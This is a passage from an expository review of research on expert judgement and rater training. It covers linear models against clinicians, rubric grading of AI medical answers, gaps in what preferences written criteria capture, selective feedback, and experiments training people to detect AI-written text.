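Goldberg chose the weights (the w's) that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' results with the real diagnoses. The average correlation was .28 for the psychologists and .31 for the formulas, and 86% of the formulas did better than the psychologist they were based on. Most still did so on patients whose ratings he had not used to fit them.

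Goldberg's explanation for how a formula can outperform the psychologist it copies is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while the formula always gives it the same rating. The formula keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores but removes the day-to-day variation, which could only make the ratings less accurate.

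An equation separates the parts:

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. G is how closely the judge's formula matches that best one. Rₛ is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's formula, and C reflects any skill that no weighted sum captures, such as reading patterns. When the formula's ratings replace the judge's, Rₛ is 1, so the second term of the equation is zero and the accuracy is G × Rₑ.

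In Goldberg's data the averages were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. The typical formula therefore scores .68 × .46 = .31. The typical psychologist's inconsistency lowers that to .24, and skill beyond the formula adds back about .05, for a total of about .29 (the observed average was .28, because multiplying averages is only approximate). The clinicians probably did see something in the patterns that the formula missed, but this added less accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

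The result also holds outside psychiatry. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 task settings from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The average correlation with the truth was .55 for people's judgements and .64 for formulas fitted to those judgements.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found a reason to doubt that the formulas capture expertise. He and a colleague, Corrigan, also built formulas that weighted everything equally, and formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each piece of information should count.

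| What people were predicting | People | Formulas fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

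Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every case. The balance experts feel they strike apparently added nothing. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at and recording it, but bad at combining what they have recorded.

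He gives a medical example from a study by Einhorn. Expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features they had recorded did. This counts against the worry, raised by Polanyi's account, that scoring details one by one will spoil an expert's verdict. It suggests that graders of AI work should score each feature separately and use a formula to combine the scores.

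Formulas do not always beat experts easily. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt, they were right about 74% of the time and their formulas about 72%. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72% of the formulas then beat their loan officers. The coding of the information can evidently affect the results.

In most of these studies the judges worked from a handful of numbers, whereas a person still has to read a tax memo to decide whether it covers the deadline. A formula also removes only random error. If all the judges overrate the same symptom, their formulas will too, and measures of agreement also miss shared errors of this kind. Averaging several raters' judgements can also provide consistency. The average rating of all 29 psychologists reached .35, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted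 to that average did no better (.33). An organisation that can afford several raters per item therefore gets much of the benefit without a formula.

### Rubrics for AI answers

Rubric-based grading of AI answers is close to the procedure that Dawes's results support. Experts decide what to look for, a grader checks one item at a time, and arithmetic produces the score. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench works this way, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies HealthBench's method to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results.

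The study graded 3,474 overviews of medical questions against 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per overview. Of these, 35,028 each applied to a single conversation and 6,152 came from a set shared across conversations. About 70% described something a good answer should contain, and the rest described something it should avoid. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checked the overview against each criterion in a separate request, and no grader gave an overall verdict.

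If judgement can be written down, people who did not write the criteria should be able to apply them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers good evidence that they can. Three physicians who had not helped write its rubrics graded AI answers, and the average kappa between each physician and a reference based on the others was .81. An AI grader reached .86 against the physicians' majority verdict. Agreement was weakest on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, where individual physicians' kappas ranged from .48 to .69. The researchers say that adjudicating the criteria about evidence was ambiguous, which suggests that these criteria still left much to interpretation.

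Physicians agree less well on HealthBench's shared criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a score of .672 for physicians judged against one another and .698 for an AI grader. The score averages success at spotting met criteria and success at spotting unmet ones, with a maximum of 1. The physicians were deciding only whether an answer met a stated criterion, so interpreting the criterion evidently still took much judgement, as the history examiner found with "explanation" and "description". AI graders also differ in how they apply criteria. The grader in *MeditronFO* was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the shared ones, so no single correction would make their grades agree.

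A more dangerous weakness is that a rubric covers only what its writers foresaw. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI answers to medical questions, planted one clinical error in each and left the rest unchanged. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of the pairs, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

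On all three benchmarks, the original and damaged answers most often got the same score. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored no worse than the safe original. Farrow and colleagues scored each comparison 1 if the original did better, .5 for a tie and 0 if the damaged version did better. A rubric that cannot tell the versions apart would average .5, and HealthBench averaged .599. A related benchmark with about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's eleven, averaged close to .5. Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest for the rubrics to detect, although the clinicians all agreed that such errors mattered.

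One remedy is to add criteria. When Farrow and colleagues wrote one for each type of error they had planted, the grader detected 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but it also flagged many genuine studies as fabricated. The researchers knew in advance which errors to look for, which people who write rubrics usually do not.

Some of the misses may be due to the graders, which were AI models. A pharmacist using the same rubric would probably notice a hundredfold overdose, but would have nowhere to record it if the rubric had no criterion on doses or general accuracy. Anyone who gives human graders a rubric should therefore also let them fail an answer for reasons the rubric doesn't list.

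### Preferences that written criteria miss

Someone who believes that judgement can be written down will reply that these rubrics are unfinished. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well improved criteria could account for people's preferences. They collected 317 million preference judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were decisions people had made for other purposes, such as accepting a paper, merging a piece of code or voting for a story.

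The researchers then tried to predict the decisions in three ways. The first used only computer programs, which can check things like whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as whether every step of a mathematical argument is justified, and had an AI model score each text on each criterion. The third trained a model directly on the texts and the decisions, so that it could learn anything in the text that correlated with being preferred, even if no one could describe it.

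They scored each method by how often it ranked a preferred text above one that was not preferred, so that guessing gives .5. The share of predictable preference that written criteria capture is then

share = (score with written criteria − .5) / (score of the directly trained model − .5)

For votes on short stories, programs alone scored .609, adding written criteria raised this to .665, and direct training reached .792. Guessing would score .5, so programs and written criteria together achieved .165 of the .292 that direct training gained over chance, or 57%. Spangher and colleagues call the other 43% the articulability gap. The share varies widely across other decisions.

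| Decision predicted | Written criteria | Direct training | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a news story on the homepage | .729 | .740 | 95% |
| Votes on jokes | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Merging a code change | .638 | .692 | 72% |
| Accepting a research paper | .668 | .777 | 61% |
| How often other papers cite it | .724 | .888 | 58% |
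| Votes on short stories | .665 | .792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues put the share at 85% or more for coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and at 61–85% for humour, fiction and academic peer review, though single tasks can fall well outside their field's range. Although humour is in the lower group, they say elsewhere that its gap is small, which surprised them. In their task-by-task results, the share is about 85% for votes on jokes and 96% for moderators' decisions to remove jokes, but only 68% for removals across a wider set of humour forums. Humour is therefore at the top of the lower group, and most of what makes a joke popular seems to be describable.

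How much written criteria capture also depends on who makes the decision. They captured the most when experts picked a few winners from a pool and the least when crowds voted, and they tended to capture less as more people were involved. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern with Collins's later work on knowledge that belongs to groups. The pattern is mildly encouraging for AI projects, whose reference scores mostly come from a few experts.

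The size of the gap depends a good deal on how hard people look for criteria. For a contest of hashtag jokes, written criteria first scored .529, barely better than guessing, and .703 after further searching, against .732 for direct training. For short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from .607 to .665. The researchers estimated that more criteria of this kind would add almost nothing, yet criteria found by three other published methods raised the score to .703. Across 13 tasks, the average gap shrank from 38% to 21% once the researchers counted these extra criteria and allowed for others not yet found, but a gap remained on most tasks. However, AI models proposed the criteria or the researchers collected them from existing sources. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, although asking an expert where to look finally produced the rule for the chicks.

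Some of the gap may also come from features that a good evaluator should ignore. A directly trained model will use length, topic or time of posting if these correlate with success. Spangher and colleagues corrected for many such features, and under their harshest correction, direct training stayed ahead of written criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks. They consider that correction too severe because it also removes real differences in quality (a story may be both longer and better). A fair estimate probably lies between the uncorrected result and the most heavily corrected one.

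Their most worrying result for anyone who trains AI models on rubrics is that selecting responses by written criteria gave up more of the unwritten preference than selecting by the directly trained model gave up of the written criteria. The researchers had AI models write 18 responses to each prompt and ranked them by both methods. The directly trained model's top choice stood, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by written criteria, while the top choice under written criteria stood at only about the 60th percentile of the directly trained model's ranking. In the stories, the written criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the directly trained model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice.

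No people judged these AI-written responses, so the asymmetry shows only how two models differ. For human-written work, there is a record of what people chose. When the two methods picked different papers as the most likely to be highly cited, the directly trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the other method. For story votes, the ratio was 1.5.

The study trained models, so it does not show that people can learn from examples what written rules leave out. The directly trained model learned from thousands of decisions per task, and in some tasks from hundreds of thousands, while a new rater may see thirty annotated examples. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, only that several other explanations fail to account for it. When two people examined texts that the written criteria had undervalued, they could often name what set the texts apart, such as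 clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found it hard to describe these qualities further. Popularity is also different from competence, so a rubric that misses what makes a story popular may still be adequate for checking a dose.

Spangher and colleagues mention one case involving human evaluators. Food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work, rather than more rules, brought them closer to agreement.

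## The view that people learn to judge only when their mistakes are corrected

More rules did not bring the food-safety inspectors closer to agreement, but reviewing one another's work did, perhaps because a colleague could tell an inspector that a particular verdict was wrong. Some researchers think people learn to judge through this kind of correction. They regard examples and criteria as a start, and expect real skill only from people who keep finding out which of their verdicts were mistaken. Colleagues can't always tell them, because inspectors who all overlook the same hazard will never correct one another about it. So this view, unlike the other two, requires a way to find out whether a verdict was right.

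### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the best-known statement of the conditions. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuition works, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which it fails. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, but they report that after several years of argument they agreed on most of the issues that matter.

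Klein studied the commanders of firefighting crews. He expected them to compare no more than two plans, but they usually thought of only one. That plan came to mind because the fire resembled others they had known over more than a decade. They imagined how it would play out, and changed or dropped it only if they saw a problem. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and interviews. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

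Kahneman and Klein explain the difference by what each job allowed people to learn. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which features of a case remind the expert of what they learned from earlier ones. This can work only if the visible features of a case predict how it turns out. A building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, and so does an infant who is developing an infection. Public information about a company is unlikely to predict its share price, because the price would already reflect it. The expert also needs long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback to learn which features matter. If either condition fails, years of experience may make the expert more confident but no more skilled.

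Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers paid too little attention to the tasks that experts perform. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found expertise in livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, test pilots and chess masters, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. The first group tended to have predictable problems, good feedback and material that does not change while they examine it. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Financial auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. A grader of AI work could be equally uneven, and years of catching wrong figures in tax memos might not make them good at noticing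 missing deadlines.

Kahneman and Klein argue that a sound intuition and an unsound one feel the same to the person who has them, so a grader might not notice the difference. Confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, so weak evidence can make people very confident if it is repetitive. A grader might therefore be more confident in an AI answer that makes the same mistaken assumption in three places than in one that makes it once. Kahneman and Klein think it is safer to judge a verdict by whether the task has regularities to learn and whether the judge has had the opportunity to learn them.

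Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He made the diagnosis by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because he carried the disease from one patient to the next on his hands. Hogarth calls this kind of learning environment wicked, meaning that the feedback is missing or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and the cases people learn from match those they will judge later.

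Learners do not always have to be corrected in person. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a set of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and led to a teaching programme for new nurses. The novices who learned to sex chicks from a sheet of paper received no feedback. In both cases, people who had learned from experience made it possible to teach others more quickly. The strict view that people learn to judge only by having their own mistakes corrected is therefore too strong, although somebody still had to learn from outcomes first.

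### Learning from accepted cases

Even prompt and truthful feedback can mislead a learner if it arrives for only some verdicts. A bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it lends the money. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail as another example, since courts can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge has released them. Researchers call outcomes that can be observed only after certain decisions selective labels.

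Suppose a grader reviews 100 AI-written memos, 80 of which are sound. Informal wording has nothing to do with soundness, but the grader believes it is a sign of careless work and rejects the 40 informal memos. Clients use the other 60 and complain about any errors, while the rejected memos are thrown away.

| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, so the grader learns the outcome | 48 | 12 | 60 |
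| Rejected, so nobody learns the outcome | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 60 memos the grader hears about, 48 turned out well, a success rate of 80%. But the grader judged only 56 of all 100 memos correctly, accepting 48 sound ones and rejecting 8 faulty ones. Someone who accepted every memo without reading it would have judged 80 correctly.

The complaints may make matters worse. The grader hears only about faulty memos that were accepted, so the natural response is to become stricter. If the grader now rejects another 30 memos for an equally irrelevant reason, about 24 of the 30 still accepted will be sound. The visible success rate stays at 80%, but the share of correct verdicts falls to 38% (24 sound memos accepted and 14 faulty ones rejected). A simple remedy is for someone to check a random sample of the rejected memos. About 80% would be sound, the same proportion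 as among the accepted ones, which would show that the grader's rule does not separate sound memos from faulty ones.

A law passed in 1979 accidentally created something close to this check. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2021) describes how it made a public medical school in Houston take 50 extra students. The school had initially rejected them, largely because of impressions from interviews in which each interviewer could ask whatever they liked. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students did not differ meaningfully from those initially accepted in how many dropped out or in their academic and clinical performance. Without the law, the interviewers would have seen only how the students they had accepted turned out.

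Statisticians can state the problem exactly. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes

P(Y = 1 | X) from P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

where Y = 1 means that the case turns out well, X is what the judge can see, and D = 1 means that the judge accepted it. A learner wants the first quantity, but the records contain only the second. For informally worded memos, the second quantity doesn't even exist in this example, because the grader never accepted one. The paper proposes that a machine should copy the human experts on cases where they are very confident and learn from outcomes everywhere else. That is sensible if the experts' confidence is justified. If they share a groundless belief about informal wording, the machine will learn that too.

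Experiments on people have been more encouraging. *Constructivist Coding* reports that learners who received selective and biased feedback performed no worse afterwards, contrary to a common concern. They had used their general knowledge of the task as well as the outcomes they saw. A follow-up, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, used Nosofsky's exemplar model to test what people store when they never learn how a case turned out. Three experiments supported the idea that they store the outcome they thought most likely.

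This way of filling gaps probably helps people whose expectations are roughly right. But the grader in the example would remember the 40 rejected memos as 40 faulty ones, and under the exemplar model each of them would make the next informal memo look worse. The experiments show that selective feedback does not always do harm, but people who begin with a mistaken belief most need to see the missing outcomes.

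### Which verdicts on AI work can turn out wrong

Evaluators of AI differ greatly in whether anything could ever show them that they were mistaken.

| Task | What could show that a verdict was wrong | When the evaluator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program works | Running it | Within minutes |
| Marking an answer to a mathematics problem | A known solution or a checked proof | At once |
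| Spotting errors that researchers planted | The researchers' record of their changes | At once |
| Grading a tax memo or medical advice | What happens to the client or patient | Months or years later, mostly for accepted work |
| Judging whether a system is safe to release | Failures in use | After release, and only for approved systems |
| Applying a content policy | A more senior person's reading of the policy | When somebody reviews the verdict |
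| Choosing the more helpful of two answers | Usually just other people's opinions | Seldom |

The first three tasks come closest to the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe. Evaluators who do them could become skilled much as chess players do, if someone tells them the results. In practice, a rater who compares two pieces of code may submit a verdict and never learn whether it was right.

People who grade professional advice or approve systems for release learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions, and they learn them late. The condo seller in the earlier tax example would run into the unmentioned deadline in August 2027, long after the grader had moved on, and might never trace the loss to the memo. An auditor who examines twenty systems a year will also see few serious failures, and some of those will have causes that no audit could have found.

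For the last two tasks, feedback usually consists of other people's opinions. It can teach a rater to apply a policy as the organisation intends, which is a real skill when the organisation has the authority to decide what its policy means. It teaches much less about whether an answer helped the person who asked for it.

An organisation can change where a task falls in the table by adding feedback to a task that lacks it. It can mix answers with planted errors into a rater's ordinary work and tell the rater straight away whether they caught them. The rater will learn about those kinds of error, though not necessarily about others.

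### Frame-of-reference training

Managers who rate their staff also lack outcomes to check their ratings against, because nobody can look up the rating an employee deserved. At first, trainers mostly warned raters about common faults, such as leniency or the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects every score. A rater can avoid both faults and still be wrong, for instance by marking everyone down regardless of merit. In the early 1980s, psychologists proposed frame-of-reference training, which is meant instead to give raters a shared standard and correct their departures from it.

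A typical session lasts less than an hour. Suppose the trainees will be rating how managers handle a difficult meeting with an employee. The trainer first hands out the rating scales and defines each dimension, such as leadership, decisiveness and sensitivity to others. The trainer then describes behaviour at different levels of each. For example, a manager who states the purpose of the meeting and asks for the employee's views would score well on leadership, while one who does neither would score badly.

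The trainees next watch a recording of a manager who does well on some dimensions and poorly on others, so that a single overall impression will not produce the right scores. They rate each dimension on their own, put their ratings on a board and discuss the differences. Finally, the trainer reveals the reference score for each dimension and uses what the manager did to explain it. Evaluators of AI tutors would instead rate a saved conversation, on dimensions that might include factual accuracy and how well the tutor responds to a pupil's mistake.

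Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) reviewed frame-of-reference training in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, alongside three other methods: warning raters about errors, teaching the dimensions alone, and training people to observe behaviour. They reported halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy separately, so readers can see whether training that removes halo or leniency also makes ratings more accurate. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated that review in *Rater training revisited*, with more than four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training is effective at improving rating accuracy, but improves some kinds more than others. The largest improvements were in behavioural accuracy, which concerns the behaviour that raters observed, and in a measure called Borman's differential accuracy.

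Borman's measure is the correlation, on each dimension, between a rater's scores and the reference scores across all the people rated. A rater can therefore do well by putting people in the right order, even if all the scores are too low. The table shows how this can differ from giving scores close to the reference scores.

| Recording | Reference score | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
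| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with the reference | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average distance from the reference | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Rater A is perfect on Borman's measure despite scoring every recording a point too low. Rater B is closer to the reference but can't tell the two weaker performances apart, or the two stronger ones. If frame-of-reference training mostly improves how raters rank performances, it should help a developer who wants to know which of several models is best. It may be less useful to a developer who releases every system that scores 3 or above, because Rater A would give a 2 to a system with a reference score of 3 and so block its release.

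### Practice, feedback and content

Frame-of-reference training includes written definitions, examples of good and bad behaviour, and correction of the trainee's own ratings, which together cover all three views of how people learn to judge. Its success therefore doesn't show which of these elements is responsible. The gains of the new psychology examiners in England are hard to interpret for the same reason.

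McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of the different parts of rater training. They also thought earlier studies had lacked rigorous control groups, which made it too easy for the training to seem effective. For example, if the trained group rates several practice recordings while the control group listens to a general talk, researchers will credit the training with anything people learn simply by rating.

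They found that repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and that feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. The training content, which was instruction meant to improve accuracy, brought raters into closer agreement but made them no more accurate than the control group. Raters can easily come to agree more without becoming more accurate. If the reference score for a recording is 4, and two raters who used to give it 3 and 5 now both give it 3, they agree perfectly but each is still one point out.

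This is the most useful experiment in the workplace literature for people who train raters of AI outputs. Many annotation projects put most of their effort into the guidelines and then measure agreement, the only result that the training content improved in the experiment. People running such a project could see agreement rise after a training session and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that their raters now judged better. The experiment suggests moving some training time from explaining the standard to rating practice cases with feedback.

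*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, an earlier master's thesis at Virginia Tech, similarly found some evidence that feedback on accuracy, without a training lecture, improves certain types of rating accuracy. Neither result means that raters can do without definitions. Someone who has never read a content policy can hardly apply it, and these experiments compared the training content with other preparation, not with knowing nothing about the task.

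The finding about practice also counts against the strict version of the view, because practice helped even without feedback, though feedback made it more effective. Rating several cases may show people how widely performance varies, or get them used to the scale, so that they stop giving a middling performance the top score just because it came first.

It is less clear how much explanation a correction needs. Kahneman and Klein ask for quick and unequivocal feedback, and telling people the right score would meet both conditions. When Davis (2014) trained experienced English teachers to score recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test, the teachers saw the reference score for each practice answer after scoring it. Before practising, they had also reviewed examples with explanations of the scores.

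Knowing the right verdict may be enough when learners already have a fair idea of what to look at. Biederman long failed to learn from correctly labelled pictures of chicks, which suggests that the verdict can be useless to learners who lack that idea. Similarly, a rater may be told repeatedly that a medical answer was unsafe without ever having heard of the drug interaction that made it so. Explanatory feedback should matter most for such faults, whereas a rater who is merely too generous may need only the score.

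### What the studies count as accurate

Nobody has an independent measure of how decisive a manager was in a recorded meeting. Researchers usually ask a small panel of experienced raters to score the recording, first separately and then together, and treat the agreed scores as correct. The panel may be three graduate students with a few years' practice as assessors. When a study reports that training improved accuracy, it generally means that trainees' scores moved closer to the panel's.

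Using several experts removes some errors and leaves others. If the experts share an error of size b, and each also makes an independent error with a typical size of s, the average of n experts has an expected squared error of

b² + s² / n

With b and s both equal to 1, a single expert is typically off by about 1.41 points and a panel of three by 1.15. A panel of a hundred would still be off by 1.00, because adding experts doesn't reduce the error they share.

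Feedback from such a panel could make a good rater worse. Suppose an AI tutor's explanation deserves 4 out of 5 because it addresses a misunderstanding the pupil showed earlier, but all three experts miss this and settle on 2. A new rater who notices it gives the explanation a 4, and the study records an error of two points. After a few corrections, the rater learns to give such explanations a 2, and the study records no error even though the rating is now two points too low.

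How much weight this deserves depends on how the experts learned to judge, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to the panel too. They note that researchers in Klein's tradition most often identify experts by asking their peers, which requires evidence that the consensus reflects successful performance. A good reputation is not enough, since the typhoid doctor had an excellent one and his colleagues would surely have chosen him for the panel. Firefighters have some evidence of performance because they can see how much of a building burned before a commander got the fire under control. People who assess managers from recordings may never learn how those managers fared. Kahneman's confidence as an army assessor similarly did not depend on his candidates' results.

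This weakens the case for correction more than the case for practice. Trainees who receive the reference scores as feedback and then do better against scores from the same source may have learned the panel's habits as well as its insight. The gain from practice alone is harder to explain as imitation, because practice gives trainees no reference scores to copy. A shared standard is still useful when an employer or an AI developer wants twenty raters to apply one policy in the same way. In that case the panel's reading of the policy is close to being the correct one, and the training is meant to move raters towards it.

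### A trial with surgeons

A randomised trial in surgery used measures that do not depend on matching a panel, and its results were less favourable. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four rating tools to assess trainees who were stitching and tying knots. Maniar compared how consistent the two groups' ratings were, how far the raters agreed at first and after a delay, and whether the scores behaved as a measure of skill should.

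The training had no significant effect on reliability or validity. Both tended to improve, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, so the training may have had a useful benefit or none. Reliability stayed below 0.8, the minimum that Maniar gives for high-stakes tests. At 0.8, roughly four fifths of the variation in scores reflects differences between the trainees, and the rest is error. Of the four tools, a single global rating scale gave the most dependable results. This lends some support to Polanyi's idea that experts judge a performance better as a whole, although the trial can't show why the scale did best.

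The surgeons may have had little to gain from such training. They had presumably watched many people tie knots, and a surgeon can quickly see whether a knot holds, so they already had better feedback than most workplace raters get. This would fit the finding that new English examiners gained more from a co-ordination meeting than experienced ones did. But the surgeons' reliability was still too low for an important examination, so their experience had not given them a common standard either. Workplace studies have found that such training brings raters' scores closer to expert scores, but the trial did not test for this. An AI developer who hires experienced professionals as graders can't assume that a short course of this kind will make them consistent, and would have to measure whether it does.

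## Experiments that trained people to judge AI outputs

Evidence from surgeons and school examiners applies only partly to people who judge AI. A smaller group of experiments has trained people on AI outputs, and these test two skills. The first is telling whether AI made something, such as a news story or a photograph. The second is telling whether an AI's answer is right, or at least whether to trust the AI with that kind of question.

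Most of the experiments are about detecting AI output, perhaps because researchers know for certain where every item came from. An improvement in accuracy therefore means that people were right more often, not that their scores moved closer to those of an expert panel. However, detection is only indirect evidence about judging quality. Someone might recognise a chatbot's prose by the words it overuses and still not know whether its medical advice is safe.

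### Three practice texts

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested short training courses on texts by GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is now long outdated. They first tested untrained crowd workers, who each read five stories, local news articles or recipes and rated each text on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The workers were right about 58% of the time when the machine-generated texts came from the older GPT-2 and 50% of the time when they came from GPT-3, the rate expected from guessing. They mentioned spelling, style and other features of form nearly twice as often as content, and different workers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite verdicts.

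The researchers then recruited 1,170 new workers and gave them one of three kinds of training. Some read extra instructions saying that repetition and factual errors could be useful clues and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Others guessed whether a person or a machine had written each of three example texts, then saw the right answer and a short explanation of the clues. A third group saw the same three texts, each paired with a text from the other source that began the same way, and guessed which of the two a machine had written.

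| Training | All texts | Stories | News | Recipes | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Paired examples | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the gain from examples was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. That gain of five percentage points is one more correct verdict in every 20 texts, or about one more for every four workers. The share of confident answers rose from half to nearly two thirds. Agreement between workers stayed close to zero, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about .06 after training on examples.

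The examples did change what people paid attention to. In a sample of explanations, trained workers commented on content twice as often as untrained workers. Clark and colleagues think content is the better thing to focus on, because GPT-3 already wrote fluently, but this focus evidently did not make people much better at judging the text.

This is a weak test of learning from examples because it used only three texts. It also combined examples with feedback, since workers had to commit to a verdict and then received a correction with reasons. The untrained workers came from an earlier round of the study, so small differences between the two groups could account for part of the five-point gain.

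### Practice with the answers revealed

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) at the University of Pennsylvania gave people far more practice by turning detection into a game. A player sees the opening sentence of a real document, then further sentences one at a time. At some point a language model (mostly versions of GPT-2) usually takes over, and the player has to say when. The game then reveals who wrote each sentence. A player earns five points for choosing the first machine-written sentence, one point less for each sentence they are late, and nothing for guessing too early.

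The players were students on an artificial intelligence course. After removing unusable rounds, the researchers had 21,646 guesses. Players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points a round, compared with 10% and 1.31 points by chance.

Students improved with practice in one section of the course but not in the other. Group A had basic instructions, played for 30 minutes and received the same course credit whatever they scored. Their scores did not rise with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −.06). Group B received a detailed guide, with a list of typical machine errors and annotated examples, and earned credit in proportion to their scores. Their scores rose with practice (the correlation was .42).

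Group A's result counts against the view that correction produces skill, because those students found out after every round exactly where they had gone wrong. But we can't tell from the study what made the difference for Group B, who had the guide, a reason to try, and a reason to play for longer. Full credit required 500 points, which would take a student of average skill about 240 rounds. In an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, though students who read guides are probably more careful players anyway. Chris Callison-Burch, who led the research, says in Penn Engineering's *In Question* that people can learn to spot machine errors "given enough examples and explicit instruction", which fits the results better than practice alone does.

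Rewarding students for their scores also led some of them to choose the last sentence every time without reading anything, because a late guess still earned some points. The researchers had to find and remove those rounds. An organisation that pays raters for matching reference scores could have the same problem.

A Czech experiment isolates the effect of feedback much better. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 native speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Both passages continued the same original document. In one pair, the machine's passage has a mushroom expert declare a love of mushrooms, then of their smell, shape and colours, in nearly identical sentences. Each participant judged 17 such pairs, plus three attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned participants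 either to learn the right answer after each pair or to get their results only at the end.

People who received immediate outcome feedback, and no other kind, were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from each pair to the next. Without it, people did not improve, whereas the workplace raters in McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment improved somewhat from practice alone.

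Feedback seems to have helped partly by making participants rely less on readability. Many assumed that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when that assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, they were about three and a half times as high. Feedback also taught people when to trust their own judgement. Those without feedback did worse than chance when they felt most certain, while the most certain people in the feedback group were also the most accurate.

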